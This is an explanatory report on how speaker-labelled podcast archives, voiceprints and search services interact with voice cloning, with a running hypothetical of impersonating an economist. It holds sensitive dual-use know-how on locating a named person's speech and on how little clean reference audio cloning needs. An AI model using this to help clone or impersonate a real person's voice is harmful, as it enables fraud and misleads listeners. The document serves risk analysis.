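# Public voice archives of prominent people and the risk of AI impersonation

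## Recorded voices, voiceprints and voice cloning: the basic ideas

Voice cloning is the generation of new speech that sounds like a particular person. Cloning software works from real recordings, and people who talk in public for a living have many online, in podcasts, broadcast interviews, lectures and legislative hearings. Other software can now sort this speech by speaker and identify the speakers by name. The result is a speaker-labelled archive, a collection of recordings or transcripts that attributes each stretch of speech to a named person. Researchers, journalists and listeners use such archives to find out who said what, but impersonators could also use them.

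Suppose a stranger wants a fake recording of an economist recommending an investment she has never heard of, and she has been a guest on forty podcasts. That is a lot of appearances, but a plausible number. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024), in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, found the writer Matt Ridley as a guest on 21 episodes from just two months of 2020. At 45 minutes an episode, the average length in the podcast dataset that *NaturalVoices* (2025) describes, the economist's appearances come to 30 hours of audio, and she may be speaking for half of it. Some real academics have already been impersonated. Varoufakis (2026), in *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, described hundreds of videos with his face and a synthesised version of his voice, and the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es (2026) found over 200 videos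 that used the image of the political scientist John Mearsheimer.

Several things have to happen before the economist's first interview can lead to harm. A podcast publishes the recording, and someone files it in an archive under her name, usually for reasons unrelated to impersonation. The stranger gives a cloning system some of her real speech, called reference audio, and gets back sentences she never spoke. A listener then has to hear those sentences and believe them. The stranger can skip only the archive, since a clip copied straight from a video site would also serve as reference audio. The term "reference audio" also covers the genuine recordings that an analyst gives to a detector, software that estimates whether a recording contains synthetic speech.

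### From a recording to a name

A podcast episode is one sound file with two or more people in it. Speaker diarization splits that file into turns by different speakers without identifying any of them. *DiariZen Explained* (Raghav, 2026) shows the typical form of the output, with Speaker A from 0.8 to 13.6 seconds, Speaker B from 13.7 to 18.4 seconds, and so on. Most systems find the stretches that contain speech, compute a numerical summary of the voice in each stretch, and group similar summaries. The labels apply only within one recording, so "Speaker A" in Monday's episode and "Speaker A" in Tuesday's may be different people. After diarization, the economist's forty appearances therefore have forty unconnected labels.

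Speaker identification attaches a name to each label. One way is to have software look for names in hosts' introductions and in episode descriptions, which usually name the guests, as Litterer and colleagues did. The other is to use a voiceprint, a numerical summary of how a person's voice sounds that makes it possible to recognise that person in other recordings. (Some laws define the word in their own way.) The speech-software company pyannoteAI makes a voiceprint from a sample of at most 30 seconds, in any language. *Speaker Identification Across Meetings*, from its competitor Picovoice, describes the usual order of work, which is to diarize first, then score each turn against a file of stored voiceprints and name the turns that match. One labelled episode featuring the economist is then enough to find her in the other thirty-nine, even where nobody mentions her name.

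### Comparing two voiceprints

A voiceprint is a list of numbers, 256 of them in the system that Raghav explains. Two lists can be compared as if each were an arrow pointing in some direction, and the standard measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |a| is the length of arrow a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative score means they point in broadly opposite directions. The score doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, so doubling every number in a voiceprint doesn't change it.

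In a simplified example with three made-up numbers per voice, the economist's stored voiceprint is (2, 1, 2). A new podcast contains two unnamed speakers, with voiceprints (2, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 2). Drawn as arrows, all three voiceprints have length 3.

- For (2, 2, 1), the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and 8 / 9 gives a similarity of 0.89.
- For (1, −2, 2), they add up to 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and 4 / 9 gives 0.44.

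To turn a score into a name, the operator needs a threshold, a score above which the software reports a match. With a threshold of 0.5, the default in Picovoice's example program, the first speaker gets the economist's name and the second does not. Both would get it at 0.4 and neither would at 0.9, in which case the archive would miss an appearance if the first speaker really is the economist. Operators can choose a poor threshold without noticing. pyannoteAI leaves the minimum confidence score at 0 out of 100 unless the customer raises it, and warns that a voiceprint may match a speaker even when its owner is not in the recording.

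### Equal error rate

Every threshold trades one kind of mistake for another, so a single accuracy figure means little unless everyone picks the threshold the same way. The usual convention is to report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal. Lower is better. Suppose a laboratory tests a system on 1,000 pairs of recordings that each come from one person, and on 10,000 pairs that each come from two different people.

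| Threshold | Same-person pairs wrongly rejected | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 900 of 10,000 (9%) |
| 0.5 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| 0.6 | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 30 of 10,000 (0.3%) |

This invented system has an equal error rate of 2%. The two error percentages must be equal, but the raw counts (20 and 200) can differ. The same measure applies to detectors of synthetic speech, whose two errors are passing synthetic speech as real and flagging real speech as synthetic.

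The figure summarises a system's performance and is not a recommended threshold. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings against cloning, uses the equal-error point as its threshold, but a bank worried about impostors would choose a stricter one and accept wrongly rejecting more genuine customers.

Current systems do very well on the standard test. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) reached an equal error rate of 0.35% on 37,611 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb, a research collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. They used only four seconds of each recording. When they degraded the recordings in 26 ways, such as with simulated compression and noise, the rate rose to 1.99%.

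Searching an archive is harder than judging pairs. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.35%, comparing one unknown voice with 10,000 stored voiceprints would produce about 35 false matches, if the test's error rate held for every comparison. Software can return just the best match, but this helps only if the speaker is in the database. Borodin and colleagues measured search separately. On VoxCeleb, an earlier version of their system put the right speaker first more than 99.9% of the time. On a rougher set of YouTube recordings, only about 74% of the top results from their best version belonged to the right person, or 77% with an extra re-ranking step.

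In *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of separating speakers and naming them on 300 artificial meetings of 8 to 30 speakers, some known to the system and some not. With the threshold strict enough that only 0.5% of the unknown speakers' segments received a name, the system correctly named 88.8% of the known speakers' segments. With 5% allowed, it named 96.8%. At the strict threshold, making the diarization software more inclined to merge different speakers lowered the share of correct names to 86.8%. Making it more inclined to split one speaker into several raised the share slightly, to 89.5%, because the pieces could each match the same stored voiceprint and be rejoined.

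### Ways of cloning a voice

In text-to-speech cloning, the user supplies a text and some reference audio, and the system reads the text aloud in the reference voice. Voice conversion starts from speech. Someone else says the words, and the system changes the sound of the voice to the target's. *From A to B to A* (2026) specifies in its definition that the conversion preserves the linguistic content. An impersonator could therefore either type a script or perform it, and the timing and emphasis of a performance can carry into the result.

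In their survey *Voice Cloning*, Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) use "voice cloning" only for text-to-speech and exclude voice conversion, but they note that other researchers use it for any technology that imitates a speaker. The wider sense suits a discussion of impersonation better, because the person who answers the phone can't tell which method produced the voice, and the method makes no difference to them. The technical distinction is also fading. In *TTSonic*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a single model from the Chinese company ByteDance that does both by recombining the same components. Lawyers usually call the product a digital replica, meaning a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or likeness.

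Cloning methods also differ in whether they change the model. In zero-shot cloning, a short sample of the voice guides the output, but the model is not trained on it. The alternative is to train an existing model further on many recordings of one person. The voice-software company ElevenLabs sells both. According to its *Voice cloning*, the instant version can produce a usable clone from less than two minutes of audio, while the professional version needs about 30 minutes of good recordings and handles different emotions and speaking styles better. The professional version requires a more expensive subscription, so independent tests would be a better guide to the size of the difference. These terms are used inconsistently. ElevenLabs describes its instant version as "few-shot", and *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, calls a system zero-shot only if it needs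 no transcript of the reference audio.

Developers also use cosine similarity to grade their clones, comparing a voiceprint of the clone with one of the real speaker. On an English test set, two genuine recordings of the same person scored 0.730 on average, and clones from *MiniMax-Speech* scored 0.738 when the system also had a transcript of the reference audio. The clones' higher score does not show that people could not hear a difference, because a voiceprint model can be excellent at telling people apart and still measure resemblance poorly. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 35 differently trained voiceprint models with listeners' ratings of how alike pairs of different speakers sounded. A model's equal error rate, a measure of how well it tells people apart, had almost no bearing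 on how well its scores agreed with the listeners (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

### Three kinds of collection

Collections called "voice archives" hold very different things, and what an impersonator could do with the economist's entry depends on what it contains.

Transcripts with names let a user search and read. Litterer and colleagues released a corpus of this kind, which contains over a million podcast transcripts and the inferred names of many hosts and guests, but no audio files. From such a collection the stranger could learn how the economist argues, which phrases she often uses and what she has already said about a given company, all of which would help in writing a script that sounds like her. Nothing in the corpus can serve as reference audio. Part of it includes word-by-word averages of pitch and a few other acoustic measures, but these only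 describe how somebody spoke and cannot be played back as speech. The transcripts would, however, show the stranger which episodes to listen to.

Recordings labelled with the speaker's name let a user play, cut and copy that person's voice. One example is VoxCeleb, a dataset that researchers built to test speaker recognition, whose first edition contains clips of 1,251 celebrities. Voice-cloning systems take this kind of audio as input, and the labels mean it is already sorted by speaker. Investigators also need these genuine recordings for comparison when a suspicious recording of one of the speakers turns up.

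A database of voiceprints lets a user check whether a particular person, such as the economist, is speaking in a new recording. It holds neither words nor playable sound. In *I Built A Cross-Episode Speaker Memory*, a hobbyist called askthegame describes setting one up for podcast episodes so that the software would recognise returning guests by voice. Such a database can help enlarge the other two kinds of collection, because it can find a person in unlabelled recordings.

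A stolen voiceprint contains no sound, but it might still help someone clone a voice. The model that Zhang and colleagues built gets its information about the speaker partly from a list of 192 numbers, which a speaker-recognition model extracts from the reference audio. It also uses the audio itself to add fine detail that makes the copy more faithful. A stored voiceprint from the same recognition model would presumably carry some of the likeness, but one from a different model would not be compatible. In either case, a few seconds of recorded speech would be more useful to an impersonator.

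One operator may keep all of these. A voice profile is a record that gathers the speech attributed to one named person. It can consist of text, audio or both, and may also contain a voiceprint.

### The added risk

The economist's voice could be cloned before anyone built an archive. Zhang and colleagues note that modern systems can work from only a few seconds of reference audio, and any one of her forty appearances probably contains hundreds of times that much. The risk that an archive adds therefore depends on what changes when software gathers her speech under her name, since the same recordings were already public across forty podcast feeds. It is the amount by which gathering them makes an impersonation of her more likely, more convincing or cheaper.

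An archive might save the stranger an afternoon of searching, or supply enough clean speech to train a model on her voice. It might matter more for someone less prominent, whose only recorded panel discussion would otherwise be hard to find. It might also help people trying to expose a fake as much as it helps the person making one. Any of these effects could be small compared with what someone can already do with one short public clip.

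## How podcast audio becomes an archive sorted by speaker

The economist's forty interviews start as sound files in forty different podcast feeds. To gather them under her name, an archive's operator has to download and transcribe the files, separate the voices in each one, identify the speakers, and work out which episodes feature the same person. Software does nearly all of this, and mistakes at each step carry over into the later ones.

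| Step | Input | Output | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Public podcast feeds | Sound files, titles, descriptions | Shows without a public feed are missing |
| Transcription | Sound files | Words with times | Misheard, repeated or invented words |
| Diarization | Sound files | Turns marked Speaker A, Speaker B | Extra speakers, two people under one label, brief speakers lost |
| Naming | Transcripts and descriptions, sometimes voice samples | Names for some of the speakers | Names of people who are only mentioned, or who speak in an advert |
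| Linking | Names or voiceprints from many episodes | One profile per person | Two namesakes in one profile, or one person in two |
| Search | Profiles and transcripts | Passages with times, sometimes sound | Someone else's words under a person's name |

Litterer and colleagues took most of these steps to build the Structured Podcast Research Corpus, and they describe the process in enough detail to show where the errors come from.

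### From feeds to words

A podcast feed is a public file that lists a show's episodes and links to the recordings. Podcast Index, a directory of such feeds, lists more than 4 million shows. Litterer and colleagues selected the 273,000 English-language shows that had released episodes in May or June 2020, and downloaded 1.3 million episodes from 247,000 of them. A collection made this way leaves out shows without a public feed, such as Joe Rogan's podcast, which was available only through Spotify when they wrote.

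Litterer and colleagues transcribed the audio with Whisper, a freely available speech-recognition model, using a small version to save computing time. Whisper gives every word an approximate timestamp, which later makes it possible to match words to voices. Transcribing the 650,000 hours of audio took roughly 220,000 hours of processor time, or about 20 minutes for each hour of audio. The most visible mistake was a phrase repeated many times in a row, typically during silence, music or a switch between languages. They therefore discarded any episode in which one four-word sequence made up more than 5% of all four-word sequences, which removed about 11% of their data. When they reviewed over 100 segments by hand, they found invented text only once. The remaining 1.1 million transcripts contain 6.6 billion words.

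### Splitting the sound by voice

Diarization needed graphics processors and took about one hour for every ten hours of audio, so Litterer and colleagues ran it on only 370,000 randomly chosen episodes. The software detected changes of speaker well but tended to label short scraps of sound as extra speakers, so the researchers dropped any speaker with less than 5% of an episode's speaking time. After that, 37% of the episodes had one speaker, 39% had two and the rest had more.

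The 5% rule also removes many adverts, but it excludes people who speak only briefly. A panellist who talks for two minutes in an hour-long discussion has about 3% of the speaking time and disappears from the results, although voices like hers are the hardest to find without an archive. Commercial software can also miss brief speakers. According to AssemblyAI's *How are individual speakers identified*, its system typically needs about 30 seconds of speech before it treats somebody as a separate person.

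The software can also put two people under one label. *Quick Update on catatp.fm* (2023) describes a hobbyist's index of every episode of a single technology podcast, with a count of each speaker's words. The counts were accurate enough to identify the one episode in which a regular host never spoke. In another episode, though, the software labelled the voice of a woman, Tiff Arment, as that of a man, Jonathan Mann, and put both people's laughter under his name too. The index runs on an old version of the diarization software because accuracy dropped sharply after an upgrade.

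### Names from the text

At this point the speakers in the archive have only labels such as "Speaker A". To find their names, Litterer and colleagues used software to collect every full name in the podcast and episode descriptions and in the first 350 words of the transcript, where hosts usually introduce themselves and their guests. A language model then classified each name as a host, a guest or neither. The last category is needed because podcasts often mention people who aren't on the show.

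To train and test the model, the researchers paid people to label 2,000 names, with three judgements for each. The labellers classed 858 as hosts, 639 as guests and 503 as neither. Half of the names came from a sample spread evenly over the 20 largest podcast categories. The other half were those an early version of the model was least confident about, and people found these harder too. Agreement between the labellers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the first half and 0.53 for the second. The finished model correctly classified 88% of the held-out test names. These all came from the first half, which is more representative of podcasts in general.

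This figure measures how often the model worked out a named person's role from the text, not how often a voice got the right name. To match names to voices, Litterer and colleagues gave the host's name to the first voice that says it. This rule works when a host opens with "I'm your host" and a name, but fails if a guest greets the host by full name first. In episodes with several hosts or guests, they did not try to match names to voices. They describe the errors of this whole stage as difficult to quantify.

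The model found at least one host or guest in 49% of the episodes, with 386,000 host names and 535,000 guest names in total. It mislabeled the actor Ryan Reynolds, who appears in a common podcast advert, as a host. Hosts who gave only a first name stayed anonymous. The system would probably identify the economist, because hosts tend to introduce an expert by her full name and an episode description usually repeats it.

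Litterer and colleagues also worried that a mistake could attribute offensive words to someone who never said them. They restrict the corpus to research and let podcast creators have their shows removed from future downloads. They do not mention a similar option for guests.

Companies sell software that names the speakers in a recording from its transcript. With AssemblyAI's *Speaker Identification*, the customer lists possible names or roles, and the software uses the conversation to match them to speakers. AssemblyAI advertises "no voice enrollment needed", meaning that nobody has to provide a sample of the speaker's voice. The software cannot supply names if none occur in the transcript. Other products compare voices. OpenAI's *Speaker Aware Meeting Intelligence* shows developers how to match the speakers in a meeting with short reference clips of known people, and Picovoice uses stored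 voiceprints. An archive that advertises "speaker identification" could be using either method.

### One person, many episodes

Suppose the software has found the economist's name in all forty episodes. Treating every identical name as one person would complete her profile, but it would also merge her with any namesake who has been on a podcast. Litterer and colleagues ran into this when they mapped which shows share guests. They had only names to go on, so they estimated how common each name was:

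estimated frequency of a full name = frequency of the first name × frequency of the last name

If 1% of the people in the data were called Maria and 0.1% were called Lopez, the estimate for Maria Lopez would be 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The formula assumes that first and last names are independent. The researchers acknowledge that they aren't, but the formula only has to rank names from common to rare. They kept only the guests whose names were rarer than the median, and dropped anyone the model had labeled a host in another episode of the same show. This left a network of 10,480 podcasts with 26,589 connections through shared guests. The method is sensible for studying podcasts in bulk, but it can't be used to find a particular person with a common name like John Smith.

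Voices can distinguish people who share a name, even when nobody has a labelled sample to start from. *Weakly-Supervised Speaker Presence Detection on Podcast Episodes* (Hollmann, 2018), a master's thesis at Leiden University, combined the names in episode titles and descriptions with voiceprints of the unnamed speakers. The idea is that if many episodes mention an economist and the same voice recurs in them, that voice is probably hers.

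Suppose five different shows mention her, but she speaks on only three and the other two discuss her book. In each episode where she speaks, her voice matches a voice in two of the other four episodes, a rate of 50%. In the two where she doesn't speak, no voice recurs, so the rate is 0. Hollmann's program calculates this rate for every mention and converts it into a probability that the person is present. In practice, the voiceprints are imperfect, so the program sometimes counts a stranger's voice as a match and sometimes misses a real one.

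Hollmann hand-labelled the mentions of 50 people, each mentioned at least 20 times. More than half of the mentions were of someone who was not speaking, so a name in the episode notes is unreliable evidence that the person speaks in the episode. The program correctly classified 85.1% of the mentions of 17 people who were not used in its training. When it identified someone as speaking, it was right 87.7% of the time, and it found 79.6% of the real appearances. It did worst with people whom podcasts often discuss but rarely interview. A frequent guest like the economist is a much easier case.

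These results are from 2018. Hollmann's voiceprints had an equal error rate of 8.79% on a test with VoxCeleb recordings. In 2026, Borodin and colleagues got 0.35% on a different VoxCeleb test, so the same method should now work considerably better.

### A voice index on a home computer

A hobbyist who posts as askthegame and signs as Benoit Meunier built a working index with very little equipment. In *Why I'm Still Not Using Deepgram for Speaker ID (Yet)*, Meunier reports starting with three clips of one podcast host, about four minutes of speech in total. A publicly available speaker-recognition model turned them into a voiceprint of 192 numbers (768 bytes). Voiceprints of 20,000 people would take up about 15 megabytes, less than the audio file of a typical episode.

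A commercial service transcribed the audio and made an initial split by speaker. The voice matching ran on Meunier's own computer. askthegame gives a processing time of 14 seconds per episode. Meunier was learning on the job and calls the work "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write the code.

How well the index works is less clear. One post reports 100% accuracy for known speakers and the other an 87.9% success rate across the whole archive, but neither describes a proper test. The first also reports similarity scores of 99.9% for returning guests, which is oddly high. *MiniMax-Speech* reports an average of 0.730 for pairs of genuine recordings of the same person, although scores from different models aren't strictly comparable. A score so close to 1 might mean that some of the comparisons involved nearly the same audio.

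At one point the database held 25 voiceprints, five from the host and 20 from unknown speakers. Meunier suspected that some of the 20 were the same people in different episodes, but had not yet written the code to merge them. Storage and computing power were evidently no obstacle for one podcast, but the speakers still had to be named and the results checked. Episode notes can supply many of the names.

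### Why a bigger archive makes more false matches

Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large collection, as the earlier calculation with 10,000 voiceprints showed. With a false-match rate of 0.1% and 20,000 profiles, the expected number of wrong matches for one unknown voice is

20,000 × 0.001 = 20

If the unknown speaker is the economist, and the system recognises her as well, her name is one of about 21 on the list. Now suppose that the episode notes name five people and the operator compares the voice only with their profiles. If the speaker is none of them, the chance of any wrong match is

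1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The software and its threshold are the same in both cases. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent and equally error-prone, and real errors would probably cluster among people who sound alike, but this doesn't alter the basic difference between 20,000 candidates and five. A large archive therefore has good reason to read the episode notes even if it has excellent voiceprints.

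Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect in *Risk of re-identification for shared clinical speech recordings*. They worried that someone could identify patients in anonymous medical recordings by comparing them with named recordings from the internet. In the main experiments, they took both the known and the unknown speakers from VoxCeleb. They first compared up to 7,205 known speakers with 163 unknown ones, only five of whom were also in the known group. They then compared 6,000 known speakers with up to 1,000 unknown ones, making up to 6 million comparisons.

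With fewer than a million comparisons, over 85% of the reported matches were correct. Above 3 million, fewer than half were, despite a strict threshold meant to avoid false matches. The paper concludes that the risk to patients appears small in practice. Its test may overstate what an outsider could do, because the model that produced the voiceprints was trained on VoxCeleb.

Their reassuring conclusion does not apply to prominent people, however, because it assumes that a given patient probably has no named recordings online and that the person searching has no other clues. The economist has forty such recordings, and someone with an unlabelled recording of a conference on monetary policy could guess that she might be on it and compare the voices with those of a handful of likely speakers. An archive of named speech makes this easier, so it can help people find still more recordings of her.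 But anyone with a single labelled interview could make the same comparison.

### Recognising a speaker from the words alone

An archive that published only transcripts, without names or sound, could still reveal something about who is talking. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested this on more than 12,500 podcast speakers. They gave a language model about 200 words from one speaker, roughly a minute and a half of talk, and 20 utterances from either the same speaker or a different one. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both samples came from the same person.

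When the two samples came from different episodes, the two best models had equal error rates between 25% and 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. SentenceBERT, an older method that compares texts by their general meaning, had about 35%. Much of its success came from the topic, because people tend to talk about the same things from one interview to the next. When both samples came from the same episode, and so from the same conversation, SentenceBERT's error rate rose to 46%, close to guessing. The language models' rates rose only to between 32% and 35%, so they must have picked up something more personal, though the experiment doesn't show what it was.

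Shortening the unknown sample from 200 words to 50 raised the error rate of GPT-5-mini, one of the two models, from 28.5% to 35.0%. Cutting the known speaker's text from 20 utterances to five made less difference. This puts famous people at a slight disadvantage, because archives hold plenty of their known speech, but five utterances already provide most of the benefit of a larger sample.

Recognition from text is still far too weak for searching an archive. With the threshold set so that only 0.1% of different-speaker pairs passed, GPT-5-mini recognised 12.1% of same-speaker pairs and Llama-3.3-70B recognised 1.1%. In the example with 20,000 profiles, an operator using GPT-5-mini would again get 20 wrong matches and would miss the right person about seven times in eight. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so stronger ones might do better.

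Some of the results may also be inflated, because a model could score points by recognising the show. In the part of the test from the Structured Podcast Research Corpus, 81.4% of the same-speaker pairs were from the same podcast series, while all the different-speaker pairs were from different series. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues reduced this imbalance, the error rates went up.

### Collections that include the sound

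The Structured Podcast Research Corpus includes names but no playable speech. VoxCeleb, which dates from before 2019, includes both names and recordings. Wiepert and colleagues report that its two editions together contain 1,281,762 recordings of 7,363 speakers. It has become a standard dataset in speaker recognition, and Wiepert and colleagues, Borodin and colleagues, and Hollmann all test on it. So a large collection of public figures' voices, sorted by person, existed well before the current generation of cloning systems.

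NaturalVoices includes the audio but is much less useful for finding a particular person. Du, Chandra and colleagues (*Natural Voices*, 2025) built it for research on voice conversion because most earlier collections consisted of people reading or acting in a studio. It contains 5,049 hours from over 6,790 podcast episodes, all under Creative Commons licences. Software has added transcripts and estimates of emotion, sound quality and background noise, so researchers can select, say, only clean recordings or only angry speech. The recordings are available at their original sampling rates and in a reduced version.

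The diarization labels in NaturalVoices, such as "SPEAKER_00", identify a speaker only within one episode, but some identities carry across episodes. Tsaprazlis and colleagues used 2,344 speakers from NaturalVoices, who appeared in an average of nearly three episodes each. Their identities presumably come from the MSP-Podcast corpus, an older collection drawn from the same recordings, with 409 hours annotated by hand. A stranger who wanted the economist's voice would still do better with the podcasts themselves, where her name is in the title.

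### Searching by speaker

People could already search the words spoken in podcasts by 2006. In *Podzinger*, Battelle (2006) described a search engine that did this and let the user click on a word to hear the recording from that point. Current services add speakers' names and cover far more shows.

The company Particle launched one of them, Radar, on August 31, 2026. *Radar by Particle*, on hunted.space, reproduces the announcement and a long comment by Particle's chief executive. Radar searches more than 130,000 podcasts and adds about 20,000 episodes a day, about as many as Litterer and colleagues could find in English for an average day in 2020. They downloaded 1.3 million episodes from two months of that year, or roughly 21,000 a day.

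Users can search by person, company, phrase or general meaning. They can also get an email or Slack alert when a particular guest appears on a new episode. After a free trial, individuals pay $29 a month and businesses pay $399. Both plans include access for other software, so an AI agent can run the searches itself.

Subscribers receive mostly text. According to MindStudio's *[Particle Podcasts] Get Episode Transcript*, which describes a connection to Particle's data, a user can request a transcript as dialogue, plain text or subtitles, and restrict it to one speaker or a stretch of time. The search company Exa, which also offers access, describes each result as a "speaker-attributed transcript window with timestamps". Public APIs' *Particle*, an entry in a directory of software services, also lists clips that users can embed in a web page to play the audio alongside the text. None of these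 descriptions mentions a way to download all of one person's speech as audio.

None mentions voiceprints either, whether sold by Particle or used internally. Exa and Public APIs both call the episodes "speaker-identified", but AssemblyAI uses nearly the same term for a service that reads names from the conversation. Particle may therefore compare voices or work entirely from text.

The distinction hardly matters to someone impersonating the economist. A search for her name would return the passages that Radar attributes to her, with timestamps, and the recordings are in the podcasts' public feeds. The impersonator would not have to find the forty episodes and listen through them for the parts where she speaks. If her name is in the episode titles, an ordinary web search would already find many of the same interviews, though not the exact minutes. Radar would save more work for someone impersonating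 the panellist whose name appears only in the introductions, provided that she spoke long enough to get her own label.

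## What a cloning system needs, and how much an archive lowers the cost

With a search service like Radar, the stranger can find the exact minutes in which the economist speaks. How much that helps depends on how much of her speech a cloning system needs and how clean the recording has to be.

### Separating the words from the voice

A recording of the economist mixes her words with the sound of her voice, her manner of speaking, the room and the microphone. A text-to-speech cloning system has to separate her voice from the words she said, because the new words come from the user's text.

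VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers introduced in January 2023, made this kind of cloning widely known. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from over 7,000 people (*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, 2023). It could then imitate someone who was not in the training data, using three seconds of that person's recorded speech.

VALL-E handles sound much as a language model handles text. An audio compressor turns each second of sound into 75 sets of eight numbers, so a three-second clip becomes

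3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 numbers

The model receives these numbers along with the speech sounds of the new text, and predicts the numbers that would follow if the same speaker went on to say that text. A decoder turns the prediction back into sound. The result is the new text spoken in the voice from the clip, though VALL-E also copied the clip's emotion and room echo.

That was nearly four years ago, and newer systems divide the work more explicitly. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. The first turns the text into a sequence of codes that mainly represent the spoken content, at 12.5 codes per second. The second adds acoustic detail, guided by the reference audio and a list of numbers that summarises the speaker. The third produces the sound wave.

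The summary of the speaker usually has a fixed size, which suggests why more speech eventually stops helping. Five minutes of speech fill the same number of values as five seconds, and can only make those values more accurate. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system in which the summary resembles a voiceprint but is trained to generate speech rather than recognise people. That system needs no transcript of the reference audio. Some others do, but speech-recognition software can supply one, so an archive's transcripts help little at this stage.

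### How much reference audio is enough

Several teams have measured the effect of clip length by giving a system progressively longer clips of a person and comparing the clones with other genuine recordings of that person. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (Turetzky and Adi, 2026) used 400 English recordings from YouTube, so its test is closest to the stranger's situation. *RSE-TTS* (2026) covers 30 speakers. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own Turkish system, covers only four. These three report cosine similarities between voiceprints, while *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports similarity ratings on a five-point scale.

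| Test | Seconds of reference audio | Similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| *RSE-TTS* | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 0.378, 0.448, 0.518, 0.569 |
| Turetzky and Adi (Qwen3-TTS model) | 3, 5, 10 | 0.556, 0.604, 0.650 |
| Saygili and colleagues | 5, 20–30 | 0.56, 0.64–0.67 |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3.87, 3.94, 4.02, 4.03 (out of 5) |

The tests used different recordings and measures, so scores can be compared only within a row. Similarity rises with the length of the recording in every test, but the gain per second shrinks. In *RSE-TTS*, going from 3 to 6 seconds added 0.070, and going from 12 to 24 seconds added 0.051. The system in that test also had a second summary of the speaker, always made from the full 24 seconds, so with only three seconds of audio it would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

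The point at which more reference audio stops helping depends on the system. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) puts it at about 4 seconds for the system it describes. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*, tested 18 openly available systems and found that most of the improvement came within the first 8 to 12 seconds, though some of the stronger systems kept improving after that. The Turkish system did best with 20 to 30 seconds and then got much worse, with its character error rate reaching 47% at a full minute.

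Using a shorter clip makes a cloned voice less like the speaker's, but has less effect on how natural it sounds. For the Qwen3-TTS model, Turetzky and Adi report predicted naturalness scores of 3.81, 3.80 and 3.78 out of 5 with clips of 3, 5 and 10 seconds. Scores were just as flat for the two other models for which they report this comparison. The ratings in *MambaVoiceCloning* did rise a little, from 4.03 at two seconds to 4.19 at eight. The stranger could therefore expect three seconds of the economist's speech to produce a clone that sounds about as natural as one made from ten seconds, but less like her.

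The choice of clip matters nearly as much as its length. Turetzky and Adi compared ten three-second clips from the same half-minute of a recording and found that using a good clip instead of a random one raised similarity by 0.077. Using a random ten-second clip instead of a random three-second clip raised it by 0.094. An archive would offer far more clips to choose from, but half a minute of one video was enough to produce the 0.077 gain.

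*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that longer reference audio improved the ratings for some speakers and lowered them for others. The researchers had made some long clips by joining short ones and some short clips by cutting up long ones, and they suspect that the unnatural joins and cuts distorted the results. They conclude that clean, continuous speech matters more than length alone. Podcast guests often talk for half a minute without a break, so a single answer from the economist would probably be enough.

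### Her manner of speaking

Voice similarity scores are a poor measure of pace, pauses and emphasis. These change with the situation, and a few seconds of speech give only one example. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system that can use much longer recordings without further training on the speaker, and tested it with 30 seconds to 30 minutes of speech. Voice similarity hardly changed with the amount of speech, but pace, emphasis and intonation came closer to the real person's, with most measures best at around 10 minutes. Similarity stayed flat partly because a separate component supplies the sound of the voice.

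Listeners also rated how closely the manner of speaking matched the real recording, on a scale from 1 to 5. For English, an ordinary system with a ten-second clip scored 3.13, and the new system with ten minutes scored 3.53. The longer recording does not explain the whole difference. An earlier version of the new system also had ten minutes but lacked a final round of training on another, very expressive speaker, and it scored only 3.20.

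Ten minutes is still less than half of what the economist says in one typical interview. Forty interviews would capture her in more moods and settings, which might help further, but Chen and colleagues varied the amount of speech and did not test its variety separately.

### Zero-shot cloning compared with further training

A large collection should be most useful to someone who trains a model further on the target's voice. The measured benefit of such training ranges from large to almost none.

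Saygili and colleagues compared their zero-shot clones with versions trained on one to five minutes of speech. Across four speakers, average similarity rose from 0.651 to 0.770 with training, and each training run took about two minutes of computing. They warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, but this increase is 0.119. Their company sells both kinds of clone.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each of 37 speakers, with an average of 1.7 hours of speech per person, and found almost no gain in voice similarity compared with using a ten-second clip. Similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.78 in English and from 0.56 to 0.57 in Chinese. The trained copies matched the speakers' pace and intonation better, but their word error rate rose from 1.32% to 1.93% in English and from 0.73% to 1.78% in Chinese. Their own system, given ten minutes of speech and no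 training on the individual, received better ratings for manner of speaking than the trained copies.

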